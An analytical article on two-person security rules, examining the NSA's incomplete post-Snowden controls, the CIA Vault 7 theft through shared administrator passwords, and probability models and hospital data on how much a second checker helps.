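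The count also leaves out any breach that both people present choose to ignore. Barksdale's navigators routinely checked only some of their missiles, and squadron leaders did not treat this as a problem. Before August 2007, nobody seems to have thought it needed reporting.

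## What did the NSA build after Snowden, and did it work?

The NSA had to build a two-person rule in a hurry after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii who had worked as a system administrator, exposed its surveillance programs. The agency decided that nobody should have access to its data centers alone and that fewer people should have privileged accounts. In 2016, outside auditors found two-person access only partly in place and the number of privileged users rising. In March 2022, the NSA's own inspector general still listed two-person access among the agency's significant unsolved problems.

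### What an administrator could do alone

The most detailed public review of the NSA's security changes after Snowden is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), which the government later released with many passages redacted. The auditors wrote that Snowden used "various techniques" to take about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

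An analyst who copied thousands of files outside his own subject would look odd. An administrator may routinely move files in bulk between servers, so a colleague who saw it would have little reason to question it. Before June 2013, the NSA does not seem to have required a colleague to be present when administrators did this.

Whether Snowden also used other people's accounts is disputed. In a 2014 memo to Congress, the NSA said that a civilian colleague had typed his password at Snowden's computer and that Snowden had captured it without the colleague's knowledge. The House Intelligence Committee's 2016 report also accused Snowden of obtaining colleagues' credentials by misleading them. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers. Neither side is neutral. The colleague had a reason to describe himself as deceived, and the NSA had a reason to prefer a story about trickery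 to one about weak controls. Snowden's denial is hardly reassuring if true, because it implies that he could collect the documents with his own access.

The dispute matters for any two-person rule that software enforces, because a captured password defeats it in the same way as a shared account does. (At the CIA, administrators shared passwords without any trickery.)

### Alexander's remedy

General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, introduced what Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) calls a two-person access system, in which no employee or contractor could reach sensitive information unless another employee approved. *A Whole Lot of Inspector General Scrutiny on Intelligence Community Networks* (2016), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, instead describes a requirement that two parties be present for some functions.

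For the data centers, the NSA chose the stricter form of the two-person rule, which requires both people to be physically present. A technician who needed to replace a disk would have to bring a second authorized person.

With an escort, a one-hour repair takes two working hours, plus any wait for the escort to become free. At 20 such repairs a week, escorting would take up half of one employee's working time. The escort has to understand the work, so the NSA could not simply post a guard.

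The NSA's remedy also included cutting the number of privileged users, which made the two-person rule harder to follow. With fewer administrators, each task that needs two takes a larger share of the staff, and a small site may have nobody else on shift. As with the Navy's two-combination safes, training more people would ease the shortage, but here it would also undo the cut. It is easier to let one person make some visits alone.

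Both changes were part of Secure-the-Net, a campaign the NSA began in June 2013 that eventually included 40 measures. They fell into three groups: tighter controls on computer systems, tighter controls on data, and closer oversight of staff. The director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015. That month the NSA told the House and Senate intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

### The 2016 audit

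In a classified annex to the intelligence bill for 2016, Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to assess whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses that Snowden exploited. From January to July 2016, the auditors examined the seven measures they thought mattered most for controlling privileged access. They visited four sites: the headquarters near Washington, NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center, and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. They did not choose the sites at random, so their results can't be generalized to the rest of the agency.

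| Measure | Verdict | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Done | Privileged users sorted into levels of access according to their tasks |
| Count of system administrators | Done | The NSA counted them and removed access from some who did not need it |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly done | Progress, but unlocked server racks and weak oversight inside |
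| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly done | Not extended to all high-risk users |
| Fewer privileged users | Not done | Number rose after the NSA reported a cut |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not done | Number rose after the NSA reported a cut |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not done | Not in place for all of them |

The fourth measure, two-stage authentication, requires one person to give two proofs of identity, such as a password and a card. It is easy to confuse with a two-person rule, but it does not involve a second person. It makes a captured password much less useful, so it is directly relevant to the disputed story about Snowden's colleague. NSA officials told the auditors that they had followed no formal process when deciding which of the highest-risk administrators would get it first.

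None of the seven measures required a second person to approve an administrator's commands, so the audit tested the two-person rule only at data centers. A second person in the machine room would help against somebody who removed a disk or connected a device directly to a server. But administrators can often work on a server from another building, and the second person would not see them copying files over the network.

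### Inside the data centers

Auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General read the data centers' procedures, interviewed managers, and reviewed logs. They found that the sites followed consistent processes when they authorized people to enter.

The auditors also tried to get into the server racks, the cabinets that hold the machines. At NSA Texas, in Utah and in North Carolina, they saw unlocked racks and unsecured sensitive equipment. The NSA had no guidance on managing the keys and did not sufficiently oversee people and equipment inside the rooms. It was the host in Texas and Utah and a tenant in North Carolina, so tenancy might explain a lapse only in North Carolina.

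Unlocked racks matter more when the two people separate. A data center can have long rows of tall cabinets, and two technicians who came in together may soon be working in different rows. A locked rack limits what each can do while out of the other's sight, which is presumably why the Navy's key rules accept barred racks in place of constant watching. With unlocked racks and little oversight, the NSA depended almost entirely on the two people to watch each other once they were inside.

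### Privileged users and data transfer agents

The NSA did worst at reducing the number of people with special access, partly because it had never known how many there were. In June 2013 it gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, a figure for its privileged users. The figure came from a spreadsheet kept by hand, which the NSA no longer had when the auditors asked for it.

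The agency then took privileged access away from a group of users, whom its deputy chief information officer said it had chosen arbitrarily, and told them to apply again by email if they needed it. They did so between July and September 2013. The NSA's records give July 2013 as the date when it completed the reduction, so it declared the job finished while people were still getting their access back. (The government has blacked out the numbers.)

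Asking people to reapply was a reasonable way to find out who needed access. But the auditors objected that the NSA should have used the total after everyone had reapplied as the starting point for cuts. Instead, the NSA compared that total with the old, undocumented figure and reported the difference as the cut. The number of privileged users then rose steadily, and the auditors tracked the increase until May 2016.

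Data transfer agents are the people authorized to move data on or off a system with removable media, such as disks or USB drives. They matter to the Snowden problem because anyone taking a large number of files needs a way to carry them. The NSA didn't know how many agents it had either. It had also kept that list by hand, and the list became corrupted in the months before the leak.

In early 2014 the NSA required everyone who wanted this authority to request it. It received fewer requests than its own unsupported estimate of the previous total, and it counted the difference as a reduction. The number of agents then grew for 12 months. The deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the purpose had been to identify and vet the agents, not to reduce their number. Vetting them was sensible and probably worth more than a small cut, but the measure on the NSA's list was to reduce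 the number, and the agency had marked it complete.

A commentary in Motherboard argued that the NSA's handling of the numbers made it likely that the agency was hiding how widespread this access was. The evidence fits poor record-keeping at least as well, since an agency that keeps its lists by hand will probably lose some of them. The article made a better point about Hal Martin, another contractor, whom the government accused of stealing terabytes of NSA data on paper and in digital form. A reliable list of data transfer agents would show whether Martin had been authorized to copy files or had done it for years without permission.

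### Was the NSA too hasty?

The auditors blamed the failures on the lack of a strategy and reported that the deputy chief information officer consistently said the agency was "more concerned with taking an action than assessing specific risks". The NSA did not document the working groups that decided what would be sufficient. Officials said they had declared some measures complete before writing the internal reports on them. The agency assessed the risks to its network in April 2016, almost three years after the campaign began.

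The NSA's technology director asked the auditors to replace the sentence about taking an action with wording about urgency. The auditors accepted that the agency had taken a "tactical and reactionary approach" under pressure, but kept the sentence. The NSA also pointed out that nobody can eliminate all insider risk, that its work changes daily, and that it does most of the technical work on a computing system shared by US intelligence agencies. It called its progress "a good news story", and the auditors agreed that it had reduced some of the risk.

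The NSA had just suffered an enormous leak in the summer of 2013, and it was probably right to tighten security before writing a strategy. But haste is a poor excuse for the next three years, when the agency could have counted its privileged users properly and corrected the reports that called the reduction complete. The NSA agreed with all the auditors' recommendations, though they thought some of its answers were incomplete and asked for more by late September 2016.

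After a redacted version of the audit came out, an NSA spokeswoman said that the agency had "never stopped seeking and implementing" stronger controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *DoD Inspector General*, and that may well be true. ExecutiveGov also listed two-person access among four measures that the NSA had "carried out", but the auditors had called that measure only partly done.

### The same finding, year after year

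The NSA's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and those reports were classified until 2018. The first public one, covering October 2017 to March 2018, found that the NSA had not properly implemented two-person access controls at its data centers and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov. The recommendation to fix this was one of several significant ones that had been open for at least six months.

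Other findings in the same report suggest why the rule was hard to apply. The NSA had no authoritative inventory of its computer systems, which would have made it difficult to confirm that every room containing them was under a two-person rule. Inspectors also found that paperwork was missing for every system they checked that needed formal approval to operate.

The finding came back in later reports:

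- Defense One's *The NSA Is Behind Schedule on Surveillance-Abuse Controls* (2019) reported it for October 2018 to March 2019.
- The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2020) repeated it for October 2019 to March 2020.
- ClearanceJobs' *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022) described it again in February 2022, apparently from the report for the middle of 2021.
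- The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) still had it in March 2022, almost nine years after Snowden.

The wording hardly changed between the 2020 and 2022 reports. Both include the finding that two-person access controls "are not properly implemented for data centers and equipment rooms", between the same complaints about security plans and virus scans. Inspectors attributed the problems to "many instances" of noncompliance across the places they visited.

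This is strong evidence that the problem lasted, but weak evidence of how bad it was. The public reports don't give the number of rooms or describe the lapses, so the same sentence could refer to a missing signature in a visitors' log or a technician who regularly worked alone beside classified servers. Inspectors also visit different sites each year, so they may have been finding new lapses at some sites while the NSA fixed old ones at others. If so, the rule worked where inspectors had recently been and was unreliable elsewhere. The reports don't mention any theft resulting from the lapses.

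The NSA was also slow with other controls, which makes it less likely that two-person access was a special case. One was a software check to stop analysts from running searches that broke surveillance rules, which the agency first promised for December 2017. By 2019 it was promising a prototype by December 2020, and in 2022 the date for the full control slipped from June of that year to February 2023. The NSA said it had other safeguards in the meantime.

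The NSA's controls on removable media followed a similar course. In early 2022 ClearanceJobs reported that the NSA had not acted on earlier recommendations about policing such media, and that a review was due by the end of December 2021. A few months later the NSA Office of the Inspector General gave its due date as 30 September 2022, and wrote that the NSA "asserts" that it has a combination of technical and administrative controls. Because data transfer agents move files on removable media, this left doubt about whether the NSA had secured both physical routes in the Snowden case, getting at the machines and carrying the data away.

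### Where the finding went

The public cannot follow the finding through the reports for later periods. Until March 2022, the inspector general described the most significant unfinished recommendations. In the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023), which covers October 2022 to March 2023, the contents page replaces that section with a full list of uncompleted recommendations. In the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024), that list gives only dates and reference numbers, and the report never mentions two-person access by name.

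The inspector general probably rewrote the section to fit a new legal requirement, so secrecy may not be the reason for the change. Each report ends with an index of what the law requires the inspector general to include. The 2022 index has an entry for "significant outstanding recommendations". The 2024 entry instead covers all earlier recommendations on which the agency has not finished corrective action. The new list is more complete, but less useful to a reader who wants to know whether anyone fixed a particular problem.

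The NSA may have closed this recommendation. It had 699 open recommendations in March 2018 and 677 four years later, but by March 2024 it had 261, and the deputy inspector general credited the agency with significant progress on both old and new ones. Inspectors had also reported the two-person fault publicly for at least four years, so it would be an obvious one to fix. But the 2024 list still has dozens of items whose reference numbers seem to mark them as inspection findings, the category that included the two-person finding in 2020 and 2022.

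The oldest items on the list, three recommendations from March 2011, can't concern a rule that the NSA introduced in 2013. They probably come from a 2011 audit, which found that staff and contractors could buy computer equipment and software without the required approvals.

In March 2024 the NSA had probably still not completed at least one recommendation about server security from nearly nine years earlier. The list includes an item dated 19 June 2015 whose reference number has the prefix used for audits, and the inspector general issued an audit of server security on that date. The Defense Department's auditors cited that audit in 2016 when they discussed the unlocked racks and poor oversight inside the data centers. The list does not describe the recommendation, which may have nothing to do with locks or two-person rules.

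The NSA Office of the Inspector General still publishes unclassified reports, including its *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026* (2026), released in May 2026. But the last public statement to describe two-person access in words seems to be the one from March 2022. The public can't confirm from a list of numbers whether the NSA has since put the rule properly in place.

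## How did shared administrator passwords expose the CIA's hacking tools?

The NSA was slow to put its two-person rule into practice, but the CIA group that wrote hacking tools seems to have had no such rule for its administrators. Its staff also shared administrator passwords. In April 2016, almost three years after the Snowden leak, someone copied the group's archives. The CIA found out on 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing material from them as Vault 7. A jury later found that Joshua Schulte, a software developer, had stolen the archives. The CIA had withdrawn his administrator rights four days before the theft.

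Most of the public evidence comes from an internal inquiry and a criminal trial. The inquiry's report, the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), is dated seven months after WikiLeaks' first publication. According to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, prosecutors used a redacted excerpt as evidence in 2020, and the Justice Department then gave it to Wyden, who released it. The task force was criticizing its own agency, so its admissions are credible. At the trial, prosecutors had to prove that Schulte took the tools, while he argued that many people could have.

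### A network the developers ran themselves

The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which spies by breaking into computers, built its tools on a closed network called DevLAN. The network had no internet connection, and staff could reach it only from the center's offices. About 200 people had access, according to the prosecution's closing argument in *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (U.S. District Court, Southern District of New York, 2022).

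Developers kept their code in a program called Stash and their shared notes in Confluence, an internal wiki. An infrastructure branch managed the network, but developers administered these two programs, partly by accident. When the CIA installed Confluence, the Operations Support Branch, a team of developers, had a server with enough space and power to run it. The programs ran on the Linux operating system, which Schulte knew well, so an earlier administrator asked him to look after them.

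Schulte told the jury that he and a colleague, Jeremy Weber, had tried from the start to hand this work to the infrastructure branch because it interfered with their real job. Prosecutors agreed that developers were never supposed to keep the work. Schulte and Weber's own branch specialized in tools that operations needed at short notice, which may be why nobody made the handover a priority.

Administrators of the two programs decided who could use each project and could read every wiki page, including pages restricted to one branch. The Operations Support Branch kept passwords on a page that all its developers could see. Any administrator who had moved to another branch could therefore see the passwords too.

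The task force found that teams across the agency also ran their own systems outside the central computing department, citing speed and mission needs. The task force called this "shadow IT" and complained that the systems' owners could decide "how or if they will police themselves".

### What the task force found

The task force called day-to-day security at the center "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator-level passwords, and the center had no effective controls on removable media such as thumb drives. It had not divided most of its sensitive cyber weapons into compartments, so a person who needed one tool could often reach others. Old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The center did not monitor users' activity or robustly audit its servers.

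DevLAN had been certified and met every CIA requirement in force at the time. The agency often reviewed and trained privileged users, but only those on its main office network. The program did not cover administrators of "mission systems" such as DevLAN, although they could reach some of the agency's most sensitive secrets.

The weak records also left the CIA unsure how much it had lost. The task force estimated that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The true figure may be nearer the bottom of that range. Schulte had reason to make the copying sound difficult, but he put the stolen backups at only 200 gigabytes or more. Commentary in Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (2020) also describes the range as an early estimate that the CIA later firmed up.

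The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of the tools. The folder was better protected, and its size of several terabytes made it harder to steal. WikiLeaks had also published older material when Gold held newer versions that were easier to use. If the task force was right, protecting this folder separately may have kept the most useful files from being stolen, even though the rest of the network was open.

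The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, almost 11 months later. The task force wrote that if a hostile state had taken the files and not published them, "we might still be unaware of the loss", and that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems.

### How a withdrawn right came back

The prosecution's account, which the 2022 jury accepted, begins with a quarrel between Schulte and another developer. On 29 March 2016 the CIA moved Schulte out of the Operations Support Branch. He remained an administrator of Stash and Confluence but lost his authority over the branch's shared code libraries. He could still read and use that code, but other developers now had to review his changes to it, which was a modest two-person rule.

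On 14 April, after Weber and a manager had refused him four times, Schulte used his administrator rights to give himself back the authority. Weber soon noticed. A prosecutor compared the discovery to a bank learning that an employee who had been taking twenties from the cash drawer also had a key to the vault. Schulte said he had acted openly. A few days before 14 April, he had told CIA security officers in a recorded interview that managers could remove his permissions but "I still have full permission to everything".

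The group's deputy chief ordered all the branch's developers removed as administrators. On Saturday 16 April, Weber and two men from the infrastructure branch came in to change the passwords and login keys. According to the prosecution, each of these steps was incomplete.

| Route to administrator power | What the CIA did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over the code libraries | Weber removed it | Wider administrator rights, which Schulte used to restore it |
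| Administrator logins to Confluence and Stash | Staff changed the passwords and keys | A saved copy of the Confluence server from just before the change |
| Administrator login to the server that ran Confluence | Weber changed the password | A login key that still worked, and a session Schulte had opened on 15 April and never closed |

The staff had saved the copy of Confluence in case the changes went wrong, so it preserved the server as it was when Schulte still had administrator access. Weber tested his own old logins to make sure they had stopped working, but on the following Monday the CIA asked Schulte himself to confirm that his were gone. He replied that all the keys had been destroyed or revoked. Prosecutors said he had just tried three logins and found that one still worked.

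On 20 April the CIA announced that it would move Confluence to the infrastructure branch's part of the network. Prosecutors said this gave Schulte a deadline. Patrick Leedom, the FBI's forensic expert, testified in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York that Schulte reverted Confluence to the saved copy that evening, which restored his administrator access. Over a little more than an hour, he copied a backup dated 3 March. He then returned the server to its state before the reversion, which erased the activity in between.

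According to *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), Schulte waited until other developers had left, then deleted hundreds of log files. He later sent the archives to WikiLeaks from his home computer and wiped its drives on 5 May.

### One suspect among 200

Schulte denied the theft at both his trials on the leak. He represented himself at the second, in 2022. The judge told both sides that the critical issue on the WikiLeaks charges was whether Schulte was the person who took the files, according to the opening-day transcript from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Schulte told jurors that because the CIA's system was insecure and poorly monitored, the government could not prove "which of the many people with access" had committed the crime, Courthouse News reported.

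Schulte argued that the backup folder had no effective access controls, so everyone on DevLAN was a suspect. Weber had testified that he could connect to the folder from his own virtual machine, and another employee, who was not the new administrator, had copied backups after the April changes. If the folder was open, Schulte argued, a thief had no need to return Confluence to an earlier state, and the prosecution's reconstruction had nothing to do with the theft. Leedom could not reproduce the folder's settings from April 2016 because, he said, they no longer existed.

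Schulte also pointed to missing evidence. Leedom had found no record of a command to copy the files, and none of the removable drives he recovered from Schulte's workplace held the backups. Someone had opened the files between 5:42 and 5:43 p.m., but a badge reader recorded Schulte outside the office vault, near a bathroom, at 5:45. He also said 200 gigabytes was too much to copy in the 75 minutes available.

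The last of these arguments is weak. Copying that much in 75 minutes requires about 45 megabytes a second, and an ordinary gigabit office network can carry more than twice that, although Schulte said the prosecution had never established DevLAN's actual speed. The badge record is a bigger problem for the prosecution, but a copy can run unattended, and two or three minutes may have been enough to start it and walk out. The missing drive is a gap in the account, though one to be expected on a network without effective controls on removable media.

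Prosecutors said the commands were missing because Schulte had deleted the records. The material on WikiLeaks also contained the same errors as the 3 March backup, and the backup files were opened while the server was in its earlier state. Leedom had found a log on Schulte's own workstation of the server being switched to the saved copy and back. Prosecutors said Schulte had searched for this log on the server, where it was not stored. During the same hour, he was messaging colleagues and emailing his boss from a second computer on the same desk. Together, this evidence makes another culprit very unlikely.

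In March 2020, Joshua Schulte's first jury deadlocked on the espionage charges and convicted him only of contempt of court and lying to the FBI, according to Neumeister (2022), *At second trial, ex-CIA employee defends himself in big leak*. At the second trial, emptywheel's *The Josh Schulte Trial Moves to Deliberations* (2022) reported that the judge seemed very impressed by Schulte's closing argument and that any outcome from full acquittal to another hung jury was possible.

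On 13 July 2022 the jury convicted him. emptywheel's *The Discovery Refrigerator* counts nine charges and the U.S. Attorney's Office lists eight, probably because the office leaves out an obstruction charge that the judge had seemed to doubt. One conviction was for sending a reporter classified information from jail, including his description of the 200 people who might have had access to the backups, whom he wanted the jury to consider as suspects.

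In February 2024 the judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years, mostly for the leak and the rest for child sexual abuse images that agents had found on his computer. "We will likely never know the full extent of the damage," the judge said, according to Newsday. At trial, a former CIA official had called the leak a "digital Pearl Harbor," and prosecutors said it cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars.

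Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) judged the leaks "largely inconsequential" because most were instruction manuals for old tools. Even if the published files mattered little, the CIA couldn't tell what else the thief had taken, so it had to treat its tools as exposed. Prosecutors said the agency shelved and rewrote them, shut down ongoing operations, and let the FBI seize the whole network.

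### How sharing a login defeats a two-person rule

Nothing in the task force's published findings or the trial suggests that DevLAN required two administrators to approve an action such as copying backups. Shared passwords would have undermined such a rule anyway.

Suppose the CIA had required approval from any two of five administrators before anyone copied the backups. If each had only a personal account, a thief among them would have to persuade or deceive one of the other four. But if all five also knew the password to a shared administrator account, the thief could make the request under his own name and approve it under the shared one. The system would count two approvals, so any one of the five could copy the backups alone. Anyone who had read the password off a wiki page could do the same.

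Sharing also weakens the record of who acted. A shared account's log can show what somebody did and perhaps from which machine, but it doesn't identify the person. Leedom's team began with the administrators as a group and examined every device on DevLAN. Tying the commands to Schulte required evidence from his workstation, messages, emails and badge records. According to Schulte, the FBI first swore to the wrong date, 7 March 2016. If he had used a colleague's computer to run the commands, the case against him would have been much weaker, and an innocent colleague might have come under suspicion.

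A shared login is also hard to take away from one person. An administrator can disable a personal account without affecting anyone else's, but removing one holder of a shared password means changing it for everyone and finding every key, open session and saved copy that would still let that person in. At the CIA, three people spent a Saturday doing this and missed some of them.

Personal accounts alone would not have been enough, because if the CIA had disabled one stored on the Confluence server, restoring the server to its earlier state would have re-enabled it. The CIA would also have needed to keep the list of valid logins on a separate machine that Schulte could not alter.

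Weber's discovery of the 14 April change suggests how a second person could have helped. The change stayed visible in a list of permissions, and Weber had a reason to look. Six days later, nobody noticed Schulte working on a server whose records he could delete himself. The NIST control that requires two people to approve the deletion of audit records would address this directly, provided that no single administrator could change the approval system. A colleague sitting next to Schulte would probably have helped less, since he would have seen a developer typing and answering messages at his own desk.

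### What the CIA changed

The government blacked out most of the task force's recommendations. One unredacted recommendation calls for separating "knowledge, tools, and people" and for giving access to hacking tools strictly by need, which would have made any one login less valuable. The unredacted passages don't propose a second approver. The task force also wanted one officer with the power to make sure all the agency's systems were secure, because nobody had been accountable for DevLAN.

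Wyden (2020) argued in a June letter that the intelligence agencies were still lagging behind the rest of government. He cited media reports that their shared top-secret network did not require two-stage authentication. A password is much harder to share if each person also has to present a card. According to SecurityWeek, a CIA spokesman would not comment on the task force's findings and said only that the agency "works to incorporate best-in-class technologies".

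## How much protection does a second person add?

In theory, a second person adds a great deal of protection. If a custodian and a partner each let a serious error through one time in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). The political scientist Jonathan Bendor, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, applied the same reasoning to car brakes. If each circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits fail together one time in 100, and three one time in 1,000.

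Two people are seldom as independent as two brake circuits, because fatigue or a shared shortcut can disable both at once. To allow for such common-cause failures, engineers estimate their share of all failures and call it β (beta). If each person fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The left-hand term covers shared causes, and the right-hand term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the terms are 0.001 and 0.000081, so the total failure probability is about 0.0011. That is about eleven times the 0.0001 expected if the two people failed independently, and about a ninth of the 0.01 for one person alone.

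Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes, so a third person with the same habits would barely reduce it. Halving β to 0.05 would cut the risk by almost half. This is a reason to choose the second person from another department, which was the intent of the State Department's patrols with the Marines in Moscow. There seems to be no published estimate of β for custodians or launch crews, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

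### A thief who has to come back

A partner is more likely to catch a thief who steals many times than one who steals once, because each theft is another chance to notice. Even a partner with only a 2% chance of noticing each theft would catch about 98 out of 100 thieves who each steal 200 times, since the probability of missing all 200 thefts is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018.

But the witness must have some view of every theft. A witness who signs the log from the next room will never catch the thief. Real units probably have a mixture of partners. If one partner in ten never looks, about 12 percent of thieves will get through 200 thefts without being caught, mostly because they have one of those partners.

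The number of visits a thief makes also matters. Whitworth made four deliveries during his year as custodian on the Niagara Falls. If he had needed only one session with the camera for each, a partner with a 2 percent chance of noticing each time would have had about an 8 percent chance of catching him, rising to 94 percent for a partner who noticed half the time. Copying the CIA's archives took about an hour on one evening, so a witness would have had only one chance to notice.

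A partner who notices something wrong also has to report it. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes Sharif Mobley, who worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He told some fellow union members that "if a holy war comes, look out", and apparently none of them reported it. The guide also cites a study of computer sabotage by insiders, in which 97 percent of the culprits had already worried supervisors or coworkers, and the organizations had ignored the signs. A detection rate of 0.02 could therefore describe a partner who notices half the thefts but reports only one in 25 of those.

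### Counting possible conspirators

If 50 people have access to a safe and any two of them can open it, there are 1,225 possible pairs of conspirators (50 × 49 ÷ 2). If the 50 form two groups of 25, and each group knows only one of the safe's two combinations, a thief needs a partner from the other group. That leaves 625 pairs (25 × 25). The Navy's "A" and "B" combinations work this way.

Counting pairs exaggerates the danger, because most people would never steal. Suppose instead that one cleared person in 100 would steal given the chance, and that each person's willingness is independent of everyone else's. The table gives the chance that a staff of 50 includes enough willing people to open the safe.

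| Who can open the safe | Chance that enough willing people have access |
|---|---|
| Anyone alone | 39% |
| Any two people | 8.9% |
| One person from each group of 25 | 4.9% |
| Any three people | 1.4% |

The true figures could be higher or lower. People willing to steal would have to find each other, and each approach to a colleague risks exposure. But thieves don't approach colleagues at random. Walker, for example, chose a friend he thought he could persuade.

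Limiting access can matter more than splitting the combination. With 20 people instead of 50, the chance that at least two are willing to collude falls to 1.7 percent. But Bunn (2004) points out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a small group may not have enough people to run a two-person rule. He also notes that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. A third person adds a good deal of protection against collusion but little against shared mistakes.

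### Why more people can be less careful

Sagan questioned the assumption of independence in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written after experts had urged Congress to post more guards at US nuclear sites. He argued that extra protection can backfire in three ways: common causes of failure; "social shirking", in which people relax because someone else is also responsible; and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer.

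He illustrated common-cause failures with aircraft engines, in a passage that Farnam Street reprints. He assumed that 40 percent of engine failures, such as fires, also disable every other engine. If each engine failed on one flight in 100, far more often than real ones do, a plane able to fly on a single engine would crash on 1.0 percent of flights with one engine, 0.8 percent with two and 1.2 percent with three. The β formula leaves out the risk that each addition brings, such as the chance that an extra person with access to a vault might commit a theft rather than prevent one.

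To model shirking, Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75 percent effective and that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replied that a proportional loss was more plausible, and tried losses of 15 and 5 percent. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job under each assumption.

| Guards | No shirking | Sagan: minus 15 points each | Bunn: 15% proportional loss | Bunn: 5% proportional loss |
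|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | over 99% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | over 99% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps under all these assumptions, including Sagan's, so the disagreement is mostly about larger groups. A pair would do worse than one guard only if each guard's effectiveness fell from 75 percent to below 50 percent because the other was there. Bunn writes that there are no public data on how effectiveness actually changes as guards are added, and suggests collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

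He also lists practical problems with adding guards quickly. A site may lower its hiring standards or make its existing guards work longer hours. Organizations that introduce a two-person rule without hiring anyone face the problem of longer hours, because the same people have to cover the extra shifts.

Later modeling partly supports Sagan. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a growing guard force and found that security eventually fell when guards could be infiltrators and management's capacity to supervise them did not grow. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration more damaging, while overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire. The simulation can test whether the argument is consistent, but it can't establish that real guards behave this way. Ghaffarzadegan also reports that one critic, Yellman, thought Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls.

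Sagan's example of overcompensation was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. Managers at the company that made its boosters dropped their objection to a cold-weather launch after a NASA official reminded them that each critical joint had a backup seal. The cold had stiffened both seals. Other accounts instead blame pressure to launch or NASA's gradual acceptance of risk. SAC similarly relaxed one safeguard when it added another, letting one officer of each crew sleep when it introduced an outside launch code in 1977. The Minot case is closer to shirking, because people relied on checks that others were supposed to have made.

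### When the same pressure reaches both people

Threats against both people can remove their independence altogether. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves held both managers' families hostage. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. Good screening and a second key-holder don't protect against a gang that can threaten two families on the same night.

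A political grievance can also affect two people at once. In June 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but she refused to exclude people by religion. That October two of them, one a personal favorite and the other a newcomer, killed her together. The second guard added no protection because the same event had apparently turned both against her.

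Conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in a database of insider crime that Bunn and Sagan cite. A two-person rule would not necessarily stop the other 90 percent, because many of those thieves presumably acted alone because they could, and some would have looked for a partner if they had needed one. Nuclear security experts seem to underestimate the risk of conspiracy. In a survey by Bunn and a colleague, none of them rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

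The arithmetic is also weaker when the danger is theft, because it uses average failure rates and a thief can choose when to act. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation monitors every Thursday because emissions from the building next door kept setting it off. Everyone who worked there would have known that theft was easier on Thursdays. Similarly, a partner who dozes on one predictable night in 100 is unlikely to miss an accident but offers little protection against a colleague who knows which night it is.

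### What hospitals have measured

Nuclear and intelligence organizations publish almost no data on how well pairs perform, so the best measurements come from hospitals. Many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient, and errors are common enough to count. The results suggest that the second person helps, but far less than they would if the two people's errors were independent.

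An early comparison, described in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The second nurse removed about 29 percent of the errors, whereas an independent partner who missed only one error in 100 would have removed 99 percent. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* similarly reports a 30 percent lower risk of missed doses where staff double-checked. Other differences between the wards or patients could have affected either figure.

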